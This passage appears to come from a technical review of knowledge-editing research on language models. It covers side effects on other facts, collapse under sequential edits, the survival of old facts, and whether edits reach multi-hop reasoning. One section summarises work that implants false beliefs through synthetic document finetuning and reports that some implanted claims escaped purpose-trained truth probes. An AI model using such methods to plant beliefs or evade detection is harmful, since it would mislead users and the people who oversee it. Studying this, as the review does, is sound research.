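Nishi and colleagues also corrected facts that the model had learned wrongly. The right answer fits the ring, so a model could conceivably take the correction and keep everything else intact. Recall still fell by about 22 points on average, so for these edits, at least, the method seems to have caused much of the damage. The loss of accuracy correlated closely with distortion ($r^2 = 0.905$), but a large, imprecise update could cause both.

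To see whether the effect carried over to a pretrained model, they edited the order of the months in Llama 3 8B Instruct. For example, the month eight months after January is September, and the edits changed it to August, July or June. They made 36 such edits with MEMIT, in batches of four, for each distance between the new answer and the correct one. As that distance grew, the ring that represents the months in the model's middle layers lost more of its shape, and the model's accuracy on a general reasoning test gradually fell. Mamba, a model that does not use the transformer design, gave similar results.

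These results are much milder than those in the toy model, even though they come from 36 edits instead of one. Few questions on a general test depend on the order of the months, so the damaged ring probably didn't cause the loss of accuracy. More likely, larger edits damaged both the ring and the model's accuracy.

### Repeated edits and collapse

Making edits one after another causes the most severe damage. Liu and colleagues traced this damage to weights that keep growing, and found that Llama 3 withstood 10,000 edits in one batch but broke down after about 2,000 made one at a time. More recent work offers further explanations and some fixes.

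*Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) describes a simple remedy: before each edit, rescale the new value vector to a length typical of the original model, keeping its direction. The test applied all 19,086 edits in zsRE and all 20,877 in CounterFact, one at a time. Rescaling was the only strategy in the comparison that showed no clear decline.

In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that repeated edits gradually disrupted the directions in which a weight matrix has its largest effect, and that the model's general abilities declined at the same time. Protecting these directions preserved much of the model's general ability over as many as 20,000 edits.

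*Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) points instead to the directions in which hidden states normally vary very little. A small edit along these directions is large compared with the usual signal, and repeated edits compound the problem. The two accounts may be compatible, since one concerns the weights and the other the hidden states.

A single edit can sometimes make a model worse at predicting ordinary text. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, found that one ROME edit raised GPT-2 XL's perplexity on such text from 17.8 to 44.5 on average, and to above one million in extreme cases. In Llama 3.2 3B, perplexity rose only from 9.46 to 9.59.

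Collapse seems to be mostly a fault of the editing methods, since changing the method can prevent it. But a model that still works may have lost some of its other facts. For example, making several edits to one subject remains difficult. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) introduces a method for this case, but the method's overall score on Llama 3.1 8B fell from 67.3% after 20 consecutive edits to 59.2% after 40.

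### How much damage a better method avoids

Comparing several methods on the same facts helps separate damage caused by a crude method from damage caused by facts sharing parts of the model. Any damage that a better method avoids was not inevitable. The remaining damage may come from sharing or from flaws in the better method.

Zhang and colleagues designed DiKE to edit one fact about a subject without changing the others. They trained a small network to split the subject's hidden state into two parts, the first for answering the question being edited and the second for answering questions about the subject's other facts. Another network reconstructs the original state from the two parts. DiKE then keeps the second part fixed and searches for a new first part that yields the new answer.

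The resulting weight change is the MEMIT change multiplied by one more matrix:

$$\Delta_{\text{DiKE}} = (U^\top U + I)^{-1}\,\Delta_{\text{MEMIT}}$$

Here $U$ is the matrix that reads the second part from the subject's state. If $U$ amplifies some direction by a factor of 3, the extra matrix shrinks the change in that direction to a tenth. Null-space editing can't separate two facts with the same key, but DiKE can try to, because it limits what the edit writes at that key. These are the FINE-KED results for Llama 3 8B:

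| Method | Score on other facts about the subject |
|---|---|
| Unedited model | 80.9% |
| ROME | 53.0% |
| MEMIT | 61.5% |
| ROME, with other facts about the subject as constraints | 62.3% |
| Fine-tuning | 62.8% |
| *AlphaEdit* | 65.6% |
| DiKE | 70.6% |

ROME lost 27.9 points and DiKE lost 10.3, so a better method can avoid well over half of ROME's loss in this test. All the edits in the table succeeded at least 98% of the time, so less effective editing does not explain DiKE's smaller loss. In GPT-J, DiKE still lost 16.3 points.

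The remaining loss may occur because the model reads some facts about a subject from the same directions, in which case no edit at this point in the model can separate them. It may also occur because DiKE's networks split the state imperfectly. Ravfogel and colleagues showed in small transformers that an edit can avoid damaging other facts that share a vector, but nobody has yet shown an equally clean edit in a large pretrained model.

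### Whether the old fact survives the edit

A model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome may still store Paris in its weights. Holmov and colleagues looked for the old fact by deleting part of the edit. They made thousands of CounterFact edits with ROME or MEMIT and trained a single mask that sets the same small fraction of the edited layer's weights to zero, whichever fact was changed. They trained the mask to make the old object more likely than the new one while removing few weights and keeping the model's output close to the original.

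They then applied the mask to edits it had not been trained on, almost all of them about new subjects. Without the mask, the old object ranked above the new one in at most 7.2% of cases. With it, the old object ranked higher in 68% to 82% of cases for ROME and 70% to 78% for MEMIT, across GPT-2 XL, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 7B. The masked model's top prediction matched the original model's in 60% to 78% of cases. The masks removed between 4.5% and 15.3% of the layer's weights.

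Holmov and colleagues measured how much each layer added to the score of the answer. In GPT-2 XL, the layer that ROME edited contributed about 35 times as much as it did in the original model. Attention in later layers then passed on far more of this signal than usual, while the later MLP layers behaved much as they had before the edit. A mask removed the excess. When the researchers kept the mask in place during editing, ROME's success rate fell from 98% to 38%. They conclude that these editing methods suppress the old fact without overwriting it.

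It is not very surprising that the old answer returns. ROME adds a matrix to the existing weights, so subtracting that matrix would restore the old answer exactly, and a mask that cancels most of the edit should restore it in most cases. It is more surprising that one mask works for so many facts, since it contains no information about any particular subject. This may be because every ROME edit to a layer multiplies its key by the same matrix $C^{-1}$, which could concentrate different edits on some of the same weights. If so, the mask is better evidence about ROME than about how the model stored the original facts.

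The claim that the mask's target is necessary for editing is also too strong, because 38% of edits still worked without it. Still, the results fit the evidence for redundant paths, since an edit in one layer leaves intact any source of "Paris" in other layers. Holmov and colleagues think suppression also explains why these edits fail to carry over to related facts, but they did not test this.

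## Whether the model reasons from an edited fact

An edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome can damage facts that should have stayed the same, such as the tower's completion date. It can also fail to update facts that should have changed, such as the tower's country. Tests for these missing changes bear mainly on independent content, because they apply only when changing one fact should change others. They also help show whether a model uses a new fact in its reasoning or only repeats it.

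### Questions about consequences

Cohen, Biran and colleagues built the RippleEdits benchmark in 2023. It has about 5,000 edits, each with questions about facts that the edit should or should not change. *PropMEND* (Liu, Durrett and Choi, 2025) lists the benchmark's six types of question. The examples below adapt them, mostly to the tower's move to Rome.

| Type | What it tests | Example |
|---|---|---|
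| Logical generalization | A fact that follows from the meaning of the relation | If Ann gains a brother, he gains a sister |
| Compositionality I | The new fact joined to a fact about the new object | Which country is the tower's city in? (Italy) |
| Compositionality II | A different starting point that leads to the new object | Which city has Gustave Eiffel's most famous tower? (Rome) |
| Subject aliasing | Another name for the subject | Where does the Tower of Eiffel stand? (Rome) |
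| Forgetfulness | Other correct objects of the same relation | Ann's other brothers stay her brothers |
| Relation specificity | Other facts about the subject | When did builders complete the tower? (1889) |

MQuAKE, which Zhong and colleagues built in the same year, focuses on multi-hop questions. Each question is based on a chain of facts in which the object of one is the subject of the next, such as $(s_1, r_1, o_1)$ and $(o_1, r_2, o_2)$. An edit changes $o_1$ to $o_1^*$, and the question names only $s_1$ and the two relations. For example, after an edit that makes Rishi Sunak the British prime minister, the answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" should change too. The edit doesn't include who Sunak's wife is, so the model has to supply that link itself.

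Both groups found that editing methods did much worse on such questions than on recalling the edited fact. Liu, Durrett and Choi later showed that even the successes in RippleEdits can be misleading. In 31.9% of their test questions, the answer appeared word for word in the sentence stating the new fact, so a model could copy it. They scored these questions separately from the rest for a 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, counting only questions whose answers the edit should affect.

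| Method | Answer appears in the new sentence | Answer does not appear |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 11.6% | 9.2% |
| Training on the new sentence | 76.0% | 7.8% |
| MEND | 64.5% | 8.2% |
| MEMIT (the better of two versions) | 22.5% | 12.7% |
| New sentence placed in the prompt | 36.7% | 22.4% |

MEND is an editing method that uses a second network to compute the weight change. Training on the sentence raised the score by 64 points where copying was enough and lowered it slightly where the model had to combine facts. The last row shows another weakness of the benchmark. Many questions concern little-known people and places, and a model that hasn't learned who Keir Starmer's siblings are can't name the prime minister's sibling, however good the edit. Failure on a multi-hop question is therefore evidence against an edit only if the model already had the other facts and could combine them.

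### Edits that ignore the words in between

A model might fail to infer the consequences of an edit because the edit links a name to an answer regardless of what the rest of the sentence means. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, tested this with negation. One edit changes the mother language of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. A model that had learned this as a fact should not complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English".

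They tried nine methods, including MEMIT, AlphaEdit and other relatives of ROME, making 2,000 edits per dataset in batches of 100. They also made the edits with the negated sentence, so that each edit was meant to make the model produce the new object after the negation, such as "English" after "is not". The table shows how often Llama 3 8B Instruct gave the new object after MEMIT edits.

| Edited with | Tested with | CounterFact | zsRE | MQuAKE | Wiki-Counterfact |
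|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "is" | "is" | 98.2% | 95.5% | 96.7% | 77.5% |
| "is" | "is not" | 69.4% | 87.0% | 60.0% | 6.2% |
| "is not" | "is not" | 97.8% | 94.8% | 95.6% | 73.7% |
| "is not" | "is" | 81.5% | 83.5% | 79.0% | 43.6% |

Liu, Xu and colleagues compare editing with adversarial attacks, which make tiny changes to an input to force a wrong output. Both are meant to steer a model to a chosen output with the least possible change, and that change need not respect meaning. They conclude that edits probably exploit shortcuts and that the whole approach to editing may be unsound.

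The algebra of rank-one edits can explain much of the table in a more ordinary way. Both sentences give the edited layer the same key at "Darrieux", so only later layers could use the word "not" to cancel the push toward "English". The result is still evidence against the idea that the edit installed a triple, because the edit depended little on the relation.

Two things weaken the test. First, language models often handle negation poorly, and "not English" is a natural thing to write about a French speaker. The main tables don't show how often the unedited model completes the negated sentence with "French", so they don't indicate how much of the problem existed before the edit. Second, the claim that every method collapsed on all four datasets doesn't fit Wiki-Counterfact, where MEMIT edits made with "is" rarely produced the new object after "is not".

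In their other test, which avoids negation, they asked the edited model whether "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English" is true or false. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and CounterFact, MEMIT edits succeeded on 93.4% of direct completions, but the model judged only 37.3% of the new statements correctly. The other eight methods scored between 27.0% and 36.3%. Guessing would give about 50%, so the model apparently still judged many statements by the old fact, or leaned toward answering "false" in general. The first explanation would fit Elhelo and colleagues' evidence that models use partly different parameters for different kinds of question.

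### Training an editor on consequences

If a method installs only the response it aims at, then an editor can try aiming at the consequences as well. Liu, Durrett and Choi did this by changing how MEND learns. Their version, PropMEND, trains MEND's second network, called a hypernetwork, in a loop:

1. Take a sentence $f$ that states a new fact, and compute the gradient that ordinary training on $f$ would use.
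2. Let the hypernetwork $g_\phi$ transform that gradient into a weight change, which gives the edited weights $\tilde W = W + g_\phi(\nabla_W L(f))$, where $L(f) = -\log p_W(f)$.
3. Ask the edited model $P$ questions $q_i$ whose answers $a_i$ follow from $f$, and adjust $\phi$ to reduce

$$L_e = -\frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P}\log p_{\tilde W}(a_i \mid q_i)$$

The original MEND uses rewordings of the edited question in the last step. After training, the hypernetwork receives only the new sentence.

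On RippleEdits questions that copying could not answer, PropMEND did as well as putting the sentence in the prompt, scoring 22.4%. Among questions that copying could not answer, it also raised the score on those whose answers should not change, from 27.7% to 35.4%. A perfectly contained edit would not have changed that score, so the weight changes probably also taught the model something general about answering such questions.

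Liu, Durrett and Choi then built a cleaner test around 189 well-known entities and 38 relations. Each item is a short story about an invented person or company. In one, Adam Jacobson was born in the United States, spent most of his adult life in South Korea and retired to China, and the model must name the currency of the country where he was born. The figures below are for Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters. The left column shows results for entities and relations that appeared in the hypernetwork's training, and the right column shows results for unseen entities and relations.

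| Method | Familiar entities and relations | New entities and relations |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 8.0% | 9.1% |
| Training on the story | 12.0% | 11.2% |
| MEMIT (the better of two versions) | 16.0% | 10.1% |
| PropMEND | 64.0% | 17.7% |
| PropMEND, larger and with more training | 98.5% | 17.8% |
| Story placed in the prompt | 63.1% | 51.9% |

A hypernetwork with 3.4 billion parameters, more than twice as many as the model it edits, nearly solved the familiar questions and made no progress on the new ones. This would happen if it had learned which facts go with each country, such as its currency and capital, and attached them all to Jacobson's name. The test model combined new facts with old ones much better when it read the story, so the remaining problem is getting it to do the same after its weights are edited. When Liu, Durrett and Choi trained a smaller version on rewordings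 of a fact instead of its consequences, its score on familiar questions fell from 56.7% to 10.6%, which suggests that an edit mostly changes what its designers train it to change.

### Training on documents from a changed world

Another way to install a fact is to train the model on many documents written as if the fact were true. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared this method, called synthetic document finetuning, with *AlphaEdit* and with the most convincing of 20 system prompts (standing instructions that come before a conversation) that asserted the false fact. They implanted 24 false claims, usually one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct.

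For each claim, they wrote several paragraphs describing a world where it is true, rather than a bare triple. The description included supporting details and possible implications, partly to settle questions that the claim leaves open. For example, a claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square leaves open whether the Earth's year would change length. A language model then wrote varied documents set in that world, such as news articles and textbooks. They trained on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. For *AlphaEdit*, they broke the same description into single-sentence edits.

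They define belief depth as how far an implanted claim behaves like something the model learned in its original training, and they measure it in three ways:

- *Generality*: the model uses the claim in tasks that don't mention it. If it has learned that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, it should use the new figure in code for a smart oven and when estimating a bakery's maintenance budget.
- *Robustness*: the model keeps the claim when told that its training included something false, when asked to find errors in a text that supports the claim, and during a four-turn debate with another model.
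- *Internal representation*: probes that separate true from false statements treat the claim as true.

*AlphaEdit* did poorly throughout, often installing one aspect of a claim or one consequence without the rest. Claims given in a system prompt carried over well to related tasks, but the model often gave them up when challenged. Claims taught by training on documents usually passed both kinds of test. In Qwen3-32B, making the model reason for up to about 1,200 tokens did not consistently weaken the six claims tested.

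The plausibility of the false claim made a large difference. The model readily accepted that the golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV tour in 2022. After training on documents about an inverse cube law of gravity, it used that law to solve physics problems but could still identify it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. The gravity claim conflicts with far more of what the model has learned than the claim about Johnson does. This fits the idea that some facts have more independent content than others, although the false claims also differ in how often the original training data contradicted them.

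Ordinary truth probes usually classified the implanted claim as true and the original fact as false, whether the claim was implanted by prompting or by document training. Slocum and colleagues then implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in Llama 3.1 8B and trained probes specifically to tell them apart, always testing on a claim left out of the probe's training. These probes caught most of the false claims, but they missed every document-trained claim about events after the model's original training data ended, and three of five about events shortly before. The synthetic documents contained more words of surprise than normal web text, so the probes may have picked up traces of that rather than disbelief.

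Slocum and colleagues conclude that changing a model's beliefs is feasible. But the comparison with *AlphaEdit* is uneven, because their documents describe a whole world and may state some of the tested consequences outright. They also found that training on varied documents, rather than rewordings of the description, was a key reason for success. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a model can come to reason from a false claim, but much weaker evidence that changing one fact is enough to make it do so. Training without the web pages and a special marker at the start of each document also affected more than the intended belief, as the model brought up the claim in answer to unrelated questions.

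### New facts in the prompt

Some updates other than weight edits also fail to reach a model's reasoning. In *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) used real facts instead of invented ones. They wrote 1,500 problems in three areas (Wikidata questions, programming and mathematics) and broke each into the facts needed to solve it, four or five on average. They asked the model about each fact ten times, counted a fact as missing if the correct answer was not the most frequent one, and supplied only the missing facts.

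Their strictest score requires a correct final answer and reasoning consistent with every needed fact. The results for the Wikidata questions, such as where the current British prime minister's spouse was born, were as follows.

| Model | No new facts | Facts in the prompt | Fine-tuned on the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | 12.5% | 13.1% | 12.7% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 4.5% | 83.6% | 4.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 10.3% | 77.7% | 10.4% |
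| GPT-4.1-mini | 22.9% | 70.8% | Not tested |

Fine-tuning on the missing facts added at most 2.1 points in any of the six open models. Putting the facts in the prompt helped the Qwen and GPT models greatly but the Llama models hardly at all. This difference may partly reflect how the models handled the prompt, since a small Llama model did gain from a new sentence in Liu, Durrett and Choi's test. In programming and mathematics, even the stronger models gained little in most cases. With the facts in its prompt, OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini used every needed fact in 77.0% of programming problems but met the strict standard in only 40.6%, so its failures often had a cause other than missing facts.

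Feng and colleagues also show why a correct answer is weak evidence that a model used a new fact. With the facts in its prompt, Llama 3.2 11B answered 34.0% of the Wikidata questions correctly, but its reasoning contained all the needed facts for only 13.2% of them. A model may think of the wrong president and still name the right birthplace for the president's spouse, if the two presidents' spouses were born in the same place. Models could get MQuAKE and RippleEdits questions right by the same kind of luck.

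### Classic edits in ordinary chat

In October 2026, Ye, Yang and colleagues reported in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* that old editing methods work much better on multi-hop questions than they appeared to in earlier tests. Those tests usually give the model an unfinished sentence, such as "The name of the position held by the father of Thomas Davis Lamb is", and check whether the right words come next. Ye and colleagues instead asked chat models complete questions in a normal conversation format, without telling them to reason step by step, and let them answer freely.

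One edit moves the origin of the musician Spike Hughes from London to Philadelphia. The question is which famous food people associate with the city he comes from, and the expected answer is cheesesteaks. Another language model scored each reply from 0 to 5 for whether it reasoned from the new fact, which they converted to a scale of 0 to 100. On 100 replies, its scores agreed closely with a human rater's (a correlation of 0.88). They made one edit at a time. These are the average scores:

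| Model | Unedited | Fine-tuning | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-0.5B | 8.4 | 33.0 | 49.6 | 47.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.4 | 17.8 | 55.0 | 52.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 5.0 | 16.6 | 64.6 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6.4 | 49.6 | 65.8 | 60.8 |

The unedited models scored low, so the effect comes from the edits. For ROME on Qwen3.5-9B, most replies scored at one extreme or the other, with 56.7% scoring 5 and 24.2% scoring 0. In one example that scored 0, from a MEMIT edit, the model stated the edited fact, then took it back and answered from the original one.

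Ye and colleagues attribute the results to compositional generalization, the ability to combine known pieces in new ways. Recent training has made chat models good at breaking a question into steps, so an edit only has to supply the first step. In support, they found that Qwen3.5-9B reasoned step by step in 81.3% of its correct answers after a ROME edit, similar to the unedited model's 75%. Once a model has written "Spike Hughes comes from Philadelphia", it can use that fact from its context, and both *PropMEND* and the Qwen results of Feng and colleagues show that models can be good at this. Correct answers that skip the written step would be better evidence that the edit had reached the model's internal reasoning, and some of the remaining 18.7% do skip it.

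The finding matters to anyone who wants to use these methods, because people mostly use language models through chat. It is less clear that reasoning skill explains it. ROME and MEMIT scores rose from the weakest model to the strongest, but the comparison covers only four models, and fine-tuning scores did not follow the same order. A chat model with half a billion parameters reached almost 50, which is surprisingly high if the result depends on strong reasoning. Ye and colleagues changed the scoring as well as the format. The older measure on the same dataset compares the probabilities of the edit's new object and the correct answer, whereas the new one grades a free reply. Grading free replies to the same questions with and without the chat format would separate the effects of the two changes.

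The published examples also need careful reading. One edit changed the official language of "English plural" from English to German, and the question asked for its language family. Both languages are Germanic, so the answer would be the same without the edit. Another edit made Tamil the original language of the Spanish play *Mariana Pineda*, and the model then described the work as a "Tamil epic poem". It correctly combined the new fact with other information about Tamil, but it also changed the play into a poem.

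The edited model did well at multi-hop reasoning in chat, but the same edits disturbed other facts about the subject. Qwen3.5-9B preferred the new object to the correct answer on 6.3% of questions about the subject's other properties, such as Hughes's profession, before a ROME edit and on 67.3% afterwards.

### What a failure to carry over shows

Suppose an edited model gives the Eiffel Tower's city as Rome but its country as France. The model may have stored the city and country separately, and the edit replaced only the city. Or the edit may have attached a new response to the tower's name without changing the model's information about Paris. The failure alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

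Ye and colleagues give a formal reason not to infer much from an edited model's failure on multi-hop questions. An edit specifies the model's output only for the edited sentence, so countless sets of weights satisfy it equally well but answer a multi-hop question differently. Which set an editor reaches depends on details of the method. For instance, MEMIT and many of its successors search for the new value vector in very large steps, which gives it an abnormal length. When Ye and colleagues used more, smaller steps in Llama 3.1 8B, MEMIT did better on every measure than a version with special constraints against these side effects. A failure that changes with the step size is weak evidence about how the model stored the fact.

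Other observations would distinguish the explanations better.

- *Does the old fact survive in other kinds of question?* If the editor replaced a stored item that serves every use, the model should also judge "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" false and keep to Rome after reasoning. If the edit only added a response, Paris should come back in places. The true-or-false results and the retraction in chat both point this way, although separate stores for different kinds of question would have the same effect.
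- *Do other facts about the subject stay the same?* Replacing one separate item should leave the tower's completion date alone. Instead, ROME-style edits reach many other facts about their subject.
- *Does the unedited model use the city to work out the country?* Researchers could swap the information about Paris for information about Rome in the hidden states while the model answers a question about the country. Agarwal's transplants show that such swaps are practical. If the answer changes to Italy, the model derives the country from the city, and a true replacement of the city should have carried over. If it stays France, the model has the country independently, and even a perfect edit to the city would leave it there.
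- *Does the fact carry over when the model learns it by ordinary training?* Training on a single sentence or story mostly failed to spread, and so did Feng and colleagues' fine-tuning, whereas varied documents worked much better. So poor carry-over is not peculiar to methods that rewrite a chosen layer, and it cannot by itself show that those methods missed the real fact.

The evidence suggests that ROME and related methods attach a new response to the subject's name rather than replace a stored fact. Their edits often fail to carry over to what follows from the new fact, and often change unrelated facts as well.

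## Other ways to pose the editing task

Some editing failures may come from how the task is posed. The triple (Eiffel Tower, located in, Rome) omits the country, the date and what happened to the tower's old site. Researchers have therefore proposed editing other things, such as events, whole documents and rules of inference, and some think new facts should stay out of the weights altogether.

### An event and the facts held fixed

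Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *EVEDIT*, argue that nobody can work out what an edit implies without first deciding which old facts to keep. They treat a model's knowledge as a set $K$ of propositions, where the model knows a proposition if it gives the right completion a high enough probability. For an edit $E$, they need three definitions:

- *Deductive closure*, $B(K)$: everything that follows logically from $K$.
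- *Deduction anchor*, $A$: the old facts that the editor assumes will stay true.
- *Editing boundary*, $B(A \cup E)$: everything that follows from the anchor and the edit together.

The editor removes each old fact whose negation lies inside the boundary, adds the edit, and takes the closure of the result:

$$D = \{p \in K : \neg p \in B(A \cup E)\}, \qquad K' = B\big((K \setminus D) \cup E\big)$$

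Suppose a model has learned that the Eiffel Tower is in France, that Rome is in Italy, and that each place lies in exactly one country. An edit then puts the tower in Rome. If the anchor, the set of facts held fixed, contains the last two facts, the tower must now be in Italy, and "The Eiffel Tower is in France" must be dropped. If the anchor contains "The Eiffel Tower is in France" instead of "Rome is in Italy", then Rome must be in France. Both results are consistent, so logic alone doesn't determine which one to choose.

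Two simple choices of anchor fail. With an empty anchor, the edit alone contradicts neither the fact about France nor the one about Rome, so both survive and together contradict it. The largest anchor keeps every old fact that the edit alone doesn't contradict, so it includes both of them and contradicts the edit. Since anything follows from a contradiction, Liu, Yu and colleagues conclude that the edited model would have to accept every proposition. By their own formula, however, the largest anchor would make the editor delete every old fact, which is no better. They think most editing work assumes an empty anchor and the RippleEdits benchmark assumes the largest one.

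Their remedy is to describe an event that suggests the anchor. They asked GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, to drop the CounterFact edits that could not happen in the future and to write a short story for each of the others. This produced 15,157 events. In one, Toko Yasuda is a professional violinist until 2023, takes up the piano in 2024 and prepares a solo concert for 2025. An edited model should still answer that she played the violin until 2023. It should answer "I don't know" when asked how many hours she practised each day, because that can't be worked out from the story.

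They also proposed Self-Edit, in which the unedited model writes questions about the event and answers them with the event in its prompt. Fine-tuning then teaches the model to recite the event before answering. The table shows how well Llama 2 7B's completions agreed with the events, on a scale from 0 to 1, for questions that the events settle.

| Method | One event | 59 events |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 0.324 | 0.304 |
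| ROME, with the event split into triples | 0.331 | Not tested |
| MEMIT, with the event split into triples | 0.334 | Not tested |
| Event placed in the prompt | 0.726 | 0.426 |
| Self-Edit | 0.512 | 0.502 |

Splitting the event into triples removed nearly all the benefit. Self-Edit held up better than the prompt as events accumulated, but it was poor at recognizing questions that an event leaves open, with an F1 score of about 0.3.

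Event-based editing does not treat facts as independent in content, because the task includes working out an event's consequences. It still represents knowledge as a list of propositions, so it provides no evidence about how a model stores them.

### Free text

An editor can also take a passage of text as the unit. In *Everything Is Editable*, Deng, Wei and colleagues (2024) wanted to edit answers that need a paragraph rather than a name, such as what a nineteenth-century politician contributed to British law. They first tested whether the choice of layer matters by running MEMIT on five neighbouring layers at a time and moving the starting layer through Llama 2. Success hardly changed with the starting layer, both on CounterFact triples and on longer answers.

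They conclude that knowledge is spread through the network. However, the experiments on GPT-J showed that an edit's success is weak evidence of where the model stored the fact.

The choice of token mattered much more. When Deng and colleagues moved ROME's edit from the subject's last token to the question's last token, its success rate on another benchmark fell from 77.9% to 44.1%. Their own method, UnKE, still works at the end of the question, in two steps, because a long passage has no single subject.

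1. Search for a vector $k^*$ that makes the model produce the whole target answer when it replaces the hidden state at the question's last token after layer 7.
2. Retrain all of layer 7, attention included, to produce $k^*$ there and leave other states alone.

If $f$ is the old layer and $f'$ the new one, the second step minimizes

$$\sum_{x}\|f'(x) - f(x)\|^2 + \sum_{j<n}\|f'(q_j) - f(q_j)\|^2 + \|f'(q_n) - k^*\|^2$$

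where $x$ runs over the tokens of a sample of ordinary text and $q_1, \dots, q_n$ are the question's tokens. At each token, the layer also reads the tokens before it.

UnKE made Llama 2 7B reproduce the answers almost word for word, scoring 99.6 out of 100 for similarity of meaning, compared with 76.5 for ROME. But the edited model could not use most of the passage's content. It scored only 42.5 on separate questions about facts in the text, compared with 94.6 for a model given the text in the prompt. Deng and colleagues call this prompting approach "cheating" because it leaves the model's own knowledge unchanged.

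Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing*, tested this weakness. On questions drawn from the edited texts, Llama 3 8B scored 17.5 for word overlap with the right answers before any edit and 17.1 after UnKE. Ordinary fine-tuning on the raw text raised the score to 36.0.

Fine-tuning had a different problem, in that facts near the end of a text were harder to recall than facts near the beginning, with word overlap falling by as much as 56%. Zhou and colleagues suspected that the model had tied each fact to everything before it. They put the preceding text back in front of the question, after checking that it didn't contain the answer, and the probability of the right answer almost recovered.

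They also prove a version of this for a simplified one-layer transformer. Suppose that "Eiffel" and a neighbouring word from the article, "engineers", together receive nearly all the attention when the model is trained to output "Rome". One training step associates "Rome" with the mixture of the two words. The model then outputs "Rome" when both words are present, but without "engineers" it reverts to something it already associated with "Eiffel".

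Training on separate sentences helped later facts slightly and hurt the earliest ones, perhaps because a lone sentence doesn't show what "he" or "it" refers to. Paraphrasing the text lowered recall at every position. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the success of synthetic document finetuning, which relied on varied documents rather than rewordings.

Zhou and colleagues had more success with an extra training term that penalizes differences between the model's predictions from the full text and from only the last few tokens. With this term, word overlap fell by 22.9% from the earliest facts to the latest, compared with 41.8% without it.

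Free-text editing drops the assumption that facts are stored separately, as Deng and colleagues say, and no longer tries to change one fact at a time. Zhou and colleagues' results are also evidence against a single store that serves every use of a fact, because a model could hold a fact and still fail to produce it without the words that used to come before it.

### The Eiffel Tower edit in three forms

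The table writes the move to Rome as a triple, an event and a document. The event and the document are invented.

| Form | What the editor receives | What it settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triple | (Eiffel Tower, located in, Rome) | The city | Whether the tower moved or always stood there, its country, and what stands by the Champ de Mars |
| Event | "In 2027, engineers took the tower apart in Paris and rebuilt it in Rome." | The tower stood in Paris until 2027, and its completion date is still 1889 | Its site in Rome, what replaced it in Paris, and whether people still treat it as a symbol of France |
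| Document | A long news article about the move, with the site, the cost and some reactions | Whatever the article reports | Which sentences are facts and which are opinions, and what follows for subjects that the article doesn't mention |

The event points to the right anchor without mentioning Italy, because a reader knows that moving a tower doesn't move a border. Stories like this suit updates better than corrections. If a model has always had someone's birthplace wrong, nothing happens in the world when an editor fixes it, and the filter in *EVEDIT* removes edits that couldn't be future events. A story about archivists finding the right birth certificate might work instead.

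A document specifies an edit most fully, but it also makes it harder for the editor to tell what has changed in the model. For example, an article about the Eiffel Tower's new location that quotes an angry Parisian might also teach the model the quotation.

### A rule of inference

Some errors come from faulty reasoning rather than false facts. A model may know that a brain aneurysm would show up on a scan as bleeding or swelling, yet wrongly conclude that a scan without bleeding rules out an aneurysm. *Reforming the Mechanism* (Lei, Wu et al., 2026) proposes editing the reasoning pattern behind such a mistake. A pattern is a template in propositional logic, such as "If A then B; not B; therefore not A", which stays the same whatever sentences replace A and B.

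Generality now means that an edit on one instance of a pattern should fix all other instances, so that a correction in mathematics also holds in medicine. Locality means that the edit should preserve the model's correct answers on other patterns. When Lei and colleagues fine-tuned on single examples with higher learning rates, generality rose and locality fell.

To find out why, they estimated which connections inside the model matter most for each pattern, and called the top-scoring ones its circuit. They then edited one pattern and measured how much accuracy on another changed. Edits disturbed the other pattern more when the two circuits were more similar. Lei and colleagues call this the Circuit-Interference Law, though the evidence is a correlation in one narrow domain. The result resembles the finding that entanglement between two facts predicts how much an edit to one disturbs the other.

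They therefore change the circuits before editing. A first round of training makes the circuits for instances of one pattern more alike and those for different patterns less alike, while other terms in the loss protect existing abilities. Ordinary fine-tuning then makes the edit. They report better generality and locality than competing methods on three levels of logic problems in Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model.

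This approach drops the claim that the model stores facts separately and tries to create some separation by training. It would not change where the model places the Eiffel Tower. At most, it could repair the inference from "The tower is in Rome" to "The tower is in Italy" in a model that fails to make it despite knowing which countries Paris and Rome are in.

### An edit as a piece of evidence

A triple also has no place for a source or a degree of confidence. In their 2024 critique, Hase and colleagues give the example of an edit that puts Seattle's Space Needle in London. A person told this would ask who said so and on what evidence, but an editing method receives neither a source nor evidence.

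They also doubt that language models have beliefs that such an edit could change. A model trained on text by millions of authors may imitate many points of view without holding one of its own, and an edit doesn't specify which of these views it should change. Training a model to be truthful may give it something closer to a single outlook, but nobody knows how much closer.

Even a model with beliefs may not have learned to revise them. It is trained to predict the next word of fixed texts, so there is little reason to expect a few more steps of the same training to make it revise its beliefs rationally. Hase and colleagues mention one contrary result, in which models sometimes learned more from sources that had proved informative.

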